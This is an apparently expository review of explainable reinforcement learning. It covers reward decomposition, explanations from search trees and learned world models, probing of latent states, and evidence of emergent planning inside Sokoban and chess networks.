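Many reward functions are already sums of different types of reward. In LunarLander, for example, the agent gets a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, small penalties for using fuel, and extra rewards that guide it towards the landing pad. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and the agent still acts on the total.

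Suppose these are the Q-values for two actions, with the other types of reward equal:

| Type of reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −8 | −20 | +12 |
| Landing bonus | 72 | 62 | +10 |
| Penalty for high speed | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Main-engine fuel | −14 | −6 | −8 |
| Closeness to the pad | 20 | 27 | −7 |
| Total | 66 | 53 | +13 |

The last column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. With a dozen types it would be a lot to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison:

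1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here they are 8 + 7 = 15.
2. Take the largest advantages until their sum exceeds that. The crash penalty alone gives 12, which isn't enough, but adding the landing bonus gives 22.
3. To show that both advantages were needed, drop the smaller one, which leaves 12. Then find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 12. Here it takes both fuel and closeness.

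Firing the engine has the higher value because the lower risk of crashing and better chance of landing outweigh the extra fuel and the slower approach to the pad. The lower speed also favours firing the engine, but firing would still have the higher value without it.

The split can mislead if the algorithm trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on, as an older method called HRA does. Suppose the pantry gives 5 for food, the closet gives 5 for warmth and the office still gives 6. HRA's value for going left is 0.81 × (5 + 5) = 8.1, because the food part is based on entering the pantry and the warmth part on entering the closet. The agent therefore goes left, but it can enter only one of the two rooms, so it gets 4.05 instead of the 4.86 it would have got by going right.

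Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The HRA agent stopped right below the treasure and kept pushing against a wall until the episode ended. Its separate values showed that it did this because of the gold. Collecting the treasure ends the episode, so the value for gold was higher for any action that kept the episode going, although the agent never went to get the gold.

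Their own method first finds the action with the highest total, then updates every part as if the agent will take that action. They proved that when the values are stored in a table, and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. In the grid, a neural-network version came very close to the exact values, while HRA's values were far off.

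*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows that the same idea works with actor-critic agents. The split applies to the critic's estimates, while the actor chooses the actions.

### Do people understand split values?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars, which show the Q-value for each type of reward, with 124 people who watched an agent play a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw the bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The 2022 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* concludes that such explanations may help laypeople see how rewards influence decisions, but that acting on them would take further steps.

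Two larger experiments gave clearer results. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different priorities for a motorway driving task and for Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward types, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants judged which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pac-Man study had 159.

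Each person was in one of four groups. Two groups saw short videos and two saw still images with reward bars. Within each format, one group saw moments picked at random and the other saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the choice of action greatly affects the Q-value.

The groups with reward bars gave significantly more correct answers in both studies. Picking better moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for the groups without bars. When two priorities were close together, though, everyone struggled. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of people who put the two in the right order:

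| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The people who watched videos did worse than chance, since guessing among three answers would give 33%. No group scored above 31% for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills.

The task suited the bars very well, because people had to judge the agent's priorities among reward types and the bars plotted its Q-values for those types. Septon and colleagues make a similar point when they discuss why HIGHLIGHTS added so little. They didn't test whether people could predict the agent's next move or what would happen after it. The bars improved people's answers but didn't make them more confident or satisfied than the HIGHLIGHTS videos did, so asking people how helpful an explanation was would have missed most of the benefit.

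Septon and colleagues trained these agents with HRA. The bars are faithful in the sense that they show the numbers the agent adds up to choose an action. But each bar is calculated as if the agent will go on to pursue only that type of reward, so a participant who read the bars as a forecast of what the agent would collect could have been badly wrong.

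## Does planning with a learned world model make decisions explainable?

Belief maps and reward bars split up a value that the agent has already stored. A planner works the value out when it has to act, so it can list the futures it compared. Suppose the agent in the hall stores only the house's transitions and rewards, and searches two steps ahead:

| First move | Second move | Predicted rewards | Return |
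|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to L | Pantry door, to P | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 |
| Left, to L | Closet door, to C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right, to R | Office door, to O | 0, 0, 6 | 4.86 |

The agent keeps the best second move for each first move, compares the resulting values, 8.1 and 4.86, and goes left. Unlike a cached value, this search shows where the agent is heading and which alternatives it rejected. The search also has a row for a closet that the policy avoids but none for a bricked-up closet, whereas a successor representation has a 0 for both.

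The search also makes some mistakes easy to find. If someone empties the pantry without updating the model, the agent still goes left, and the first row still has a 10. The row accurately shows why the agent chose a bad action. Anyone who knows that the pantry is empty can see which entry is wrong, but they couldn't find the mistake from a stored value of 8.1.

So the claim that model-based agents explain themselves has some merit. But the house is an easy case because it has only three routes and the search reaches the end of each one. If the search stopped after one step, it would have to score room L with a stored value of 9, and the explanation would no longer include the pantry.

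Many agents with a world model don't search when they act. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes planning with imagined rollouts from using them to train a policy that then reacts directly to each state. An agent trained in the second way doesn't generate possible futures when it chooses an action, so there are none to examine for that decision.

### What a Monte Carlo tree search records

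Most problems have too many futures to list, so planners explore only some of them. Monte Carlo tree search does this by running many simulations from the current state. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, uses a version that He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe in detail. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current state, repeatedly take the action with the highest score, using the formula below.
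2. On reaching a state that is new to the tree, add it and estimate its value with a value network.
3. Use this estimate and the predicted rewards along the way to update the average value Q and the visit count N of every action taken.

The score of action a in state z is

Q(z,a) + c × π(a|z) × √(total visits to all actions in z) / (1 + N(z,a))

Here π(a|z) is the probability that a policy network assigns to action a, and c is about 1.25 in small searches. After the last simulation, MuZero picks a move at random, with more-visited moves more likely to be chosen.

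The saved tree therefore contains predicted states and rewards, average values and visit counts. The averages include simulations that took worse actions, so they aren't values under the best policy. If 8 of 10 simulations through the left door go on to the pantry and 2 to the closet, the average for left is 6.48 instead of 8.1.

Visit counts can also mislead because the policy network affects which actions the search tries. Suppose the network gives left a probability of 95% and right 5%. We divide the rewards by 10, so left has an average of 0.81, and we count an untried action as 0. After 100 simulations through the left door, left's score is 0.81 + 1.25 × 0.95 × 10/101 = 0.93 and right's is 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.63. The search won't try the right-hand door until it has run about 200 simulations. If it stops before then, the right-hand door's count of zero doesn't mean that the agent evaluated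 the office and rejected it.

A larger search considers more alternatives, but its tree is harder to read. Each simulation typically adds one state, so a search with 400 simulations produces a tree of about 400 states for a single move.

### Asking questions about a saved tree

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the relevant part of a search tree and explain it. If the tree has too little evidence about an action, the system runs more simulations from that point. This helps answer "what if" questions, but the new simulations can't explain the original choice, because the planner didn't have their results when it acted.

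The system was tested on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. A rule-based component with a person in the loop correctly judged whether the tree could answer each question. The language model identified which action the question was about in 15 cases. Its final explanations mentioned risk in 19 cases and passed all the checks in 15, but the checks covered only whether the explanation mentioned the key evidence.

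A complete record of the search doesn't guarantee an accurate summary of it, as the paper's sample explanation shows. The explanation gives the correct main reason for going left, which is that left had the highest average value (−0.733, against −0.761 for right and −0.789 for down). But it puts the risk of going down at 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. At 34.1%, down would have been safer than left, which had a risk of 58.4%. The explanation also doesn't mention going up.

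### Models that predict images and models that predict values

In the house, the model predicts named rooms, but a learned model usually predicts an internal state, which is a list of numbers that a network computes from the input. Whether anyone can interpret those numbers depends partly on what the model learned to predict.

DreamerV3 belongs to a line of agents that learn to reconstruct their observations. Its model has a decoder that turns an internal state back into an image. MuZero's model has no decoder and learns only to predict rewards, values and the move probabilities that the search produces.

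| | DreamerV3 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to predict | Next internal state, image, reward, whether the episode continues | Reward, value, move probabilities |
| Can it show an imagined state as an image? | Yes | Only if someone adds a decoder |
| What the agent uses the model for | Training its policy in imagined rollouts | Searching before each move, and producing training targets |

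DreamerV3 can produce pictures of the future but doesn't compare futures when it chooses an action. MuZero does compare them, but it represents them as lists of numbers. Without extra work, neither provides the kind of explanation we got in the house example.

According to *Reinforcement Learning*, EfficientZero adds a term to MuZero's training loss that pulls each predicted internal state towards the one computed from the next real observation. The predictions become more consistent but still aren't readable.

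### Value equivalence

There is a good reason to leave out the images. A network with limited capacity may waste much of it on details that don't affect the reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, formalise what a model needs to get right instead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

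(T v)(s) = E[ R(s,a) + γ v(s′) ]

where a comes from the policy and s′ from the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of the two.

Suppose a model of the house has all the rewards correct but makes one false prediction, that the office door leads to the pantry 60% of the time and to the closet 40% of the time. The value of room R is then 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4, which is correct. The values of the pantry, closet and office don't depend on the policy, so this model gives the correct value for every policy in the house. A planner that uses it will always make the correct choice, but its explanation for going right will be a 60% chance of reaching the pantry, even though the door always leads to the office.

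The internal states don't have to correspond to rooms either. A model could represent room L by the pair (10, 0), the rewards behind its two doors. A garage whose doors led to the same rewards would get the same pair. The pair is enough to choose a door, but not to reconstruct what the room looks like.

Fewer models count as equivalent to the true one if they must give the same updates for more functions. Take a function that is 1 in the office and 0 everywhere else. For room R, the true model gives an update of 0.9 and the false one gives 0, so they are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions eventually leaves only the true model. If all six rooms had two doors, this would take two policies that always choose different doors and six independent functions, such as one for each room that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

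In Grimm and colleagues' experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. Designers can therefore face a tradeoff between performance and predictions that people can understand.

### How well does MuZero's model predict unfamiliar actions?

He et al. tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. From states that the agents reached in play, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones over up to 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout, the same lengths used in training.

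When the model predicted rewards for the agent's own policy, its errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its training data.

Next, they tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This is a serious problem for explanations that compare actions, because someone who asks "why not go right?" is usually asking about an action the agent rarely takes, where the model's predictions tend to be least reliable.

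He and colleagues also measured how much the model helps the agent find better actions. They replaced the value network in the search with random rollouts inside the model, then ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, the search gave some useful results in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

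So the policy network keeps the search near actions that the model predicts well, which helps performance. But the search then partly checks what the policy network already favoured. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), which He et al. also cite, found that in most of the tasks it studied, planning after training brought no significant improvement over the policy network. In those tasks, a search tree may add little to an explanation of why the agent plays well.

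### Decoding MuZero's imagined states

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero and trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They then gave the model a real sequence of moves and decoded its predictions up to 20 steps ahead.

In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry by step 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. The model predicts only five steps ahead during training, and errors grew sharply beyond that point.

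The decoded Breakout screen had no ball, even with no prediction involved. Yet this agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball, so its internal state probably contained that information. A decoded image can therefore leave out what the action depended on.

The decoder also changes the agent being studied, because its errors affect the training of the whole network. With the decoder, scores fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found that learning to reconstruct observations made MuZero's model more accurate but did not fundamentally change the role of planning. Still, pictures from an agent trained with a decoder are only indirect evidence about an agent trained without one.

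Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku. In some branches, a stone was placed on an occupied point, and others continued after the game had ended. In one of these, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the value network still correctly favoured Black. In a wider test, its values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game.

Such branches would look absurd in an explanation, but they don't necessarily lead to a bad decision, because the search averages many estimates and their errors can cancel out. If two positions are both worth 0.6 and the network gives them 0.9 and 0.3, the average is right though both estimates are wrong. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averaging over 15 or 30 successive predicted states greatly reduced the error. This makes the overall value more reliable than any single line of play a person might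 choose to read.

Averaging over more simulations does not always improve decisions. Increasing the search beyond 400 simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. When the model is inaccurate, a more thorough search can lead to a worse action even though it produces a longer explanation.

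### Are Dreamer's predictions more accurate?

A model that learns to reconstruct images might follow the real world more closely than one that doesn't. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, comparing DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, with two agents whose models don't. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, while LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns only to predict its own next internal state and plans after training.

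Each model received a starting point and a recorded sequence of actions, then predicted ahead without seeing any more images. The R² score measures how closely its predicted internal states matched the ones it computed from the real images. A perfect match scores 100%, and predictions no better than always guessing the average score 0%.

In CartPole, DreamerV3's predictions ten steps ahead scored 95.2% when its input was the exact positions and speeds, but 63.8% when it worked from images. TD-MPC2's score fell from 97.4% to 29.6%. Across the three tasks in the study, both agents could earn high rewards despite very inaccurate predictions. LeWM's predictions scored 96.7% from images, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from exact states. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate short predictions weren't enough.

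DreamerV3 can cope with poor long predictions because each new image updates its internal state before it acts. That also means an imagined future may have little to do with its next action. The test used random actions to cover many situations, so the models may be more accurate on the paths the agents usually follow. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all world models fail this way. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller model that stays accurate over long horizons.

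Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used linear probes to look for recognisable facts inside IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that predict Atari screens. In Breakout, the probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly in both models. For the ball's horizontal position, R² was 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, but for its vertical position it was below 0.6 in both.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more. This is weak evidence that the model uses the positions, since a large enough shift in almost any direction would probably change its predictions. A better test would compare these shifts with shifts of the same size in random directions, and check whether shifting along the "ball" direction moves the predicted ball.

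Even an accurate probe doesn't show that a model is good for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working models on PushT, a block-pushing task. Probes for the physical state had an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 in all four, but success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. A model can represent the block's position accurately and still predict the effects of a push poorly, or lead the planner to compare outcomes poorly.

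Training can make a model easier to read. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained a network partly to make chosen facts readable by a linear probe. Those facts became easier to recover, and in some situations the model's predictions also drifted less.

### Generating explanations from a world model

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3 to show people how the surroundings would have had to differ for the agent to do what they expected. An ordinary world model can predict what would have happened after another action. The reverse model starts from the action the person wanted and its result, and predicts the state that came before. It is trained on the same data as the ordinary model, with the order of events reversed.

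Singh and colleagues tested it in a modified version of Crafter where an agent makes coffee from ingredients such as lava. They trained the agents in a fixed environment and deliberately made them brittle. They then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed or took a poor route. Seventy people watched videos of four such cases and tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Everyone saw snapshots from the video, and 37 also saw images from the reverse model.

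| What changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All cases | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The improvement is large, and people who saw the generated images also reported less mental effort. But the agents had always trained in the same surroundings, so a generated image could help just by showing what the kitchen used to look like. An ordinary photograph from training might have worked as well, but no group in the study saw one.

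The explanation is also supposed to give a state where the agent would choose the action, but the reverse model finds a state where the action was possible, and the agent wouldn't necessarily choose it there. In the house, suppose someone asks what would have made the agent go right. Going right leads to room R, and the state before that is the hall. But the agent was already in the hall and went left.

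The model that generates the states is trained on the agent's own behaviour, so it will tend to produce states where the agent did take the action. That makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't establish that it is true. Singh and colleagues don't report testing this directly by giving the generated state to the policy and checking whether it takes the wanted action.

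## Can plans be found inside an agent trained without a model?

A policy's output for the hall, "left", doesn't include where left leads, but the network may compute more than it outputs. It could link the picture of the hall directly to the left door, or it could work out a route to the pantry and then take the first step. Model-free training rewards both equally. If the network does work out a route, that route would be somewhere in its activations, and anyone who found it could explain the action by the agent's destination.

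### What counts as planning?

MuZero plans because its designers wrote a search that uses its learned model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that an agent without an explicit model plans. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what it does.

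An agent can meet one condition without the others. If it always heads for the lamp, its next ten moves may be easy to predict from its activations, even though it hasn't compared the consequences of different moves. A network could also compute a good route that its later layers don't use. Some of the language models in the Grid task may have computed the values of moves without using them.

Bush and colleagues tested an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

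The agent's network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer's memory has 32 channels. A channel is a grid that matches the board, with one number per square. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

A DRC network trained only on rewards behaves as if it plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it can process the first screen ten times before it moves. Extra time could also help with other kinds of computation, so this result doesn't establish that the network plans.

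### Finding the agent's future moves

Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each correct label is up, down, left, right or never, based on what happens in the rest of the episode.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers stored for its own square, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw description of the board, and these did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline considerably but made little difference to the probes on the agent's memory. The memory for a square therefore already contains information about what the agent will do there.

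The baseline is weak, though. The raw description of a square is seven numbers, which don't show where the other boxes and targets are, so any network that combined information from across the board would give a probe an advantage over the baseline, whether or not it planned. Probes on an untrained copy of the network would have been a useful second comparison.

### Watching a plan form

Next, the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board and watched them change. Often several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the arrows first marked a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it would push a box to.

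The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately over those ticks, as we would expect if the agent was still working out its plan.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less systematic because it comes from individual examples. A route can change for reasons other than the network rejecting the first one because of its consequences.

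### Changing the plan

The last test changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that list to the network's memory of a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there.

The researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. In 200 levels the choice was between two paths for the agent, and in another 200 it was between two routes for a box. Each set came from 25 designs in eight orientations. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way, which it wouldn't normally do.

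| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes were untrained, with weights scaled to a similar size. Their averages are rough, since the standard deviation across five probes was over 30 percentage points for the agent's route. For the trained probes it was at most 2.4 points.

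These results are strong evidence for the third condition, that plans influence actions. The researchers edited a few squares, some of them several moves away, and the agent solved the whole level by a different route. However, the "never" marks stayed in place at every step, so an agent that merely avoided marked squares one at a time would also have taken the long route. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows on the rest of the board also changed to the long route, which suggests that the edits altered a plan.

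### What the channels store

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights of another DRC network, trained on two billion moves. They found that probes were largely unnecessary because many individual channels represent future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

The researchers sorted the network's 96 channels, 32 in each layer, into groups by hand. For some groups, they also measured how often editing the channels made the agent take a different action, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play.

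| Channel group | Channels | What it represents | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will go, in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will go, in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions | not given |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, all squares | 4 | The next move | 99.7% |
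| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not given |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | not given |

The two highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning. The next-action channels come just before the output, so one would expect edits there to change the move even in an agent that doesn't plan. The 86.3% for box movement is better evidence. Agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

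Edits based on linear probes worked 82.5% of the time for box movement but only 20.7% for agent movement. Taufeeque and colleagues say the difference arises because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

They then erased what certain channels had carried over from earlier moves, but let the network recompute those channels from the current screen. Doing this to the 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

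### How the network builds a path

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from the square itself and its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues describe how these produce a plan:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture raise the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent, which creates short pieces of path.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these pieces by one square at a time. For a push to the right, one kernel copies the value rightwards from a box, and another copies it leftwards from a target.
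3. Other kernels pass the value from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn a corner. They are weaker, so paths go straight where possible.
4. Walls and other obstacles add negative values that stop the path. The extension kernels also copy these negative values back along the path, which weakens it.
5. If two directions compete at the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.
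6. The next-action channels pick out the part of the plan at the agent's own square.

In a simplified example, a path reaches a junction where going straight has a value of 0.8 and turning has a value of 0.3. Each extension of the path passes on 80% of a value. If there is a wall three squares ahead with a value of −1, the junction eventually receives −1 × 0.8³ = −0.51. This lowers the value of going straight to 0.29, just below the value of turning, so the path turns instead.

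To test this, the researchers changed the negative values at obstacles to positive ones. In one level, the network then tried to join its paths through a wall. Across examples from 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, which represent moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for short-term channels. This is the best evidence for the second condition because it shows how the network rejects a path that can't work.

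The extension kernels are also part of an implicit world model. A kernel that moves a "push right" value one square to the right encodes what happens when the agent pushes a box right. In the Crafter critic, by contrast, the edits changed only the estimated value, so they did not show whether the critic predicted anything about the next state.

### Does the agent choose a path because it is shorter?

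The agent loses 0.1 points for every step and usually takes the shortest route, but "it chose this path because it is shorter" does not quite describe what happens inside the network.

The network usually chooses the shorter path because all paths grow at about the same speed, so a short one connects a box to its target sooner and then suppresses the others. The path channels don't represent a path's length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly completed paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, the network chose the shorter one.

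The plan faithfully shows where the agent is heading. But even a complete plan doesn't show why the agent chose it over the alternatives, which the researchers found only by studying how the network builds plans.

### Larger boards and unexplained channels

Understanding the mechanism also helped the researchers fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, which were 10 × 10 including the outer walls. On the larger boards, the values faded as a path grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Scaling up the kernels that update and maintain the memory let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. The researchers also had to replace the network's final layer with a small probe, because the original layer works only on boards of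 the training size.

The account is still incomplete. The 21 unlabeled channels make up more than a fifth of the total and are among the 37 whose erasure cut the solve rate by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. They did find similar path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't unique to one training run.

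### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, studies the policy network without the search. The network isn't a plain model-free case, because it learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, and so learned from a planner.

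Like the DRC, Leela's network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until White's next turn.

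To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's computation for another. They changed a small detail of each position, such as one piece, and copied the resulting activations into the original computation one square at a time. Patching the square of White's move after next in layer 10 cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.

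They also found a component that passes information from that later square to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in it to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could predict the square of the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe couldn't have computed the move by itself.

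Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also used probes to find some information about the seventh move ahead (counting both players' moves), but their accuracy was low. The results varied a lot between types of puzzle, so the network may look ahead in some positions and rely on simpler patterns in others.

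### Correct plans that the network doesn't follow

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela often computes the right move and then plays another. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, which show what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't.

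They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles. The squares of future moves still mattered, and probes could predict the player's move after next with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The look-ahead appeared to work normally, but something in the later layers overrode it.

Most of the correct moves were forcing ones, such as checks and captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think that its later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they pushed the activations away from guarding against the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

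This supports their explanation, though perhaps less strongly than it appears to. In a separate set of puzzles, the network with the same change solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so favouring aggressive moves in general will solve some puzzles without restoring a forgotten plan.

Finding a plan inside an agent isn't enough to explain its action. Someone who read the look-ahead in a forgotten puzzle could give a convincing account of a sacrifice that the network never played. The DRC interventions are valuable because they connect the plan to what the agent did.

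### Do capable agents need a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took a different approach. They proved that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have a model of its environment encoded in its policy, whatever its network looks like. Their theorem concerns a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as input along with the state. It makes these assumptions:

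- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent goals that offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". The agent's first action shows which alternative it treats as more likely to succeed.

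In a simplified version, a stiff door in the house opens on 60% of pushes. The agent presses one of two buttons, and the door is then pushed ten times. With the first button, the agent succeeds if the door opens at most k times. With the second, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k = 5, the second button has a 63% chance of success, so a good agent presses that. When k = 6, the first has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. From the switch at 6 out of 10, we can estimate the door's chance of opening as 0.6 without looking inside the agent or pushing the door ourselves.

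Repeating this for every action and next state gives a complete transition model. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.6, δ = 0.04 and goals of up to 51 stages, the error is at most 0.1. With 5,001 stages, it is at most 0.01. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P = 0.01 and goals have up to 51 stages, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event ever happens.

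The number of stages matters because an agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is optimal.

They also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and see only part of the state.

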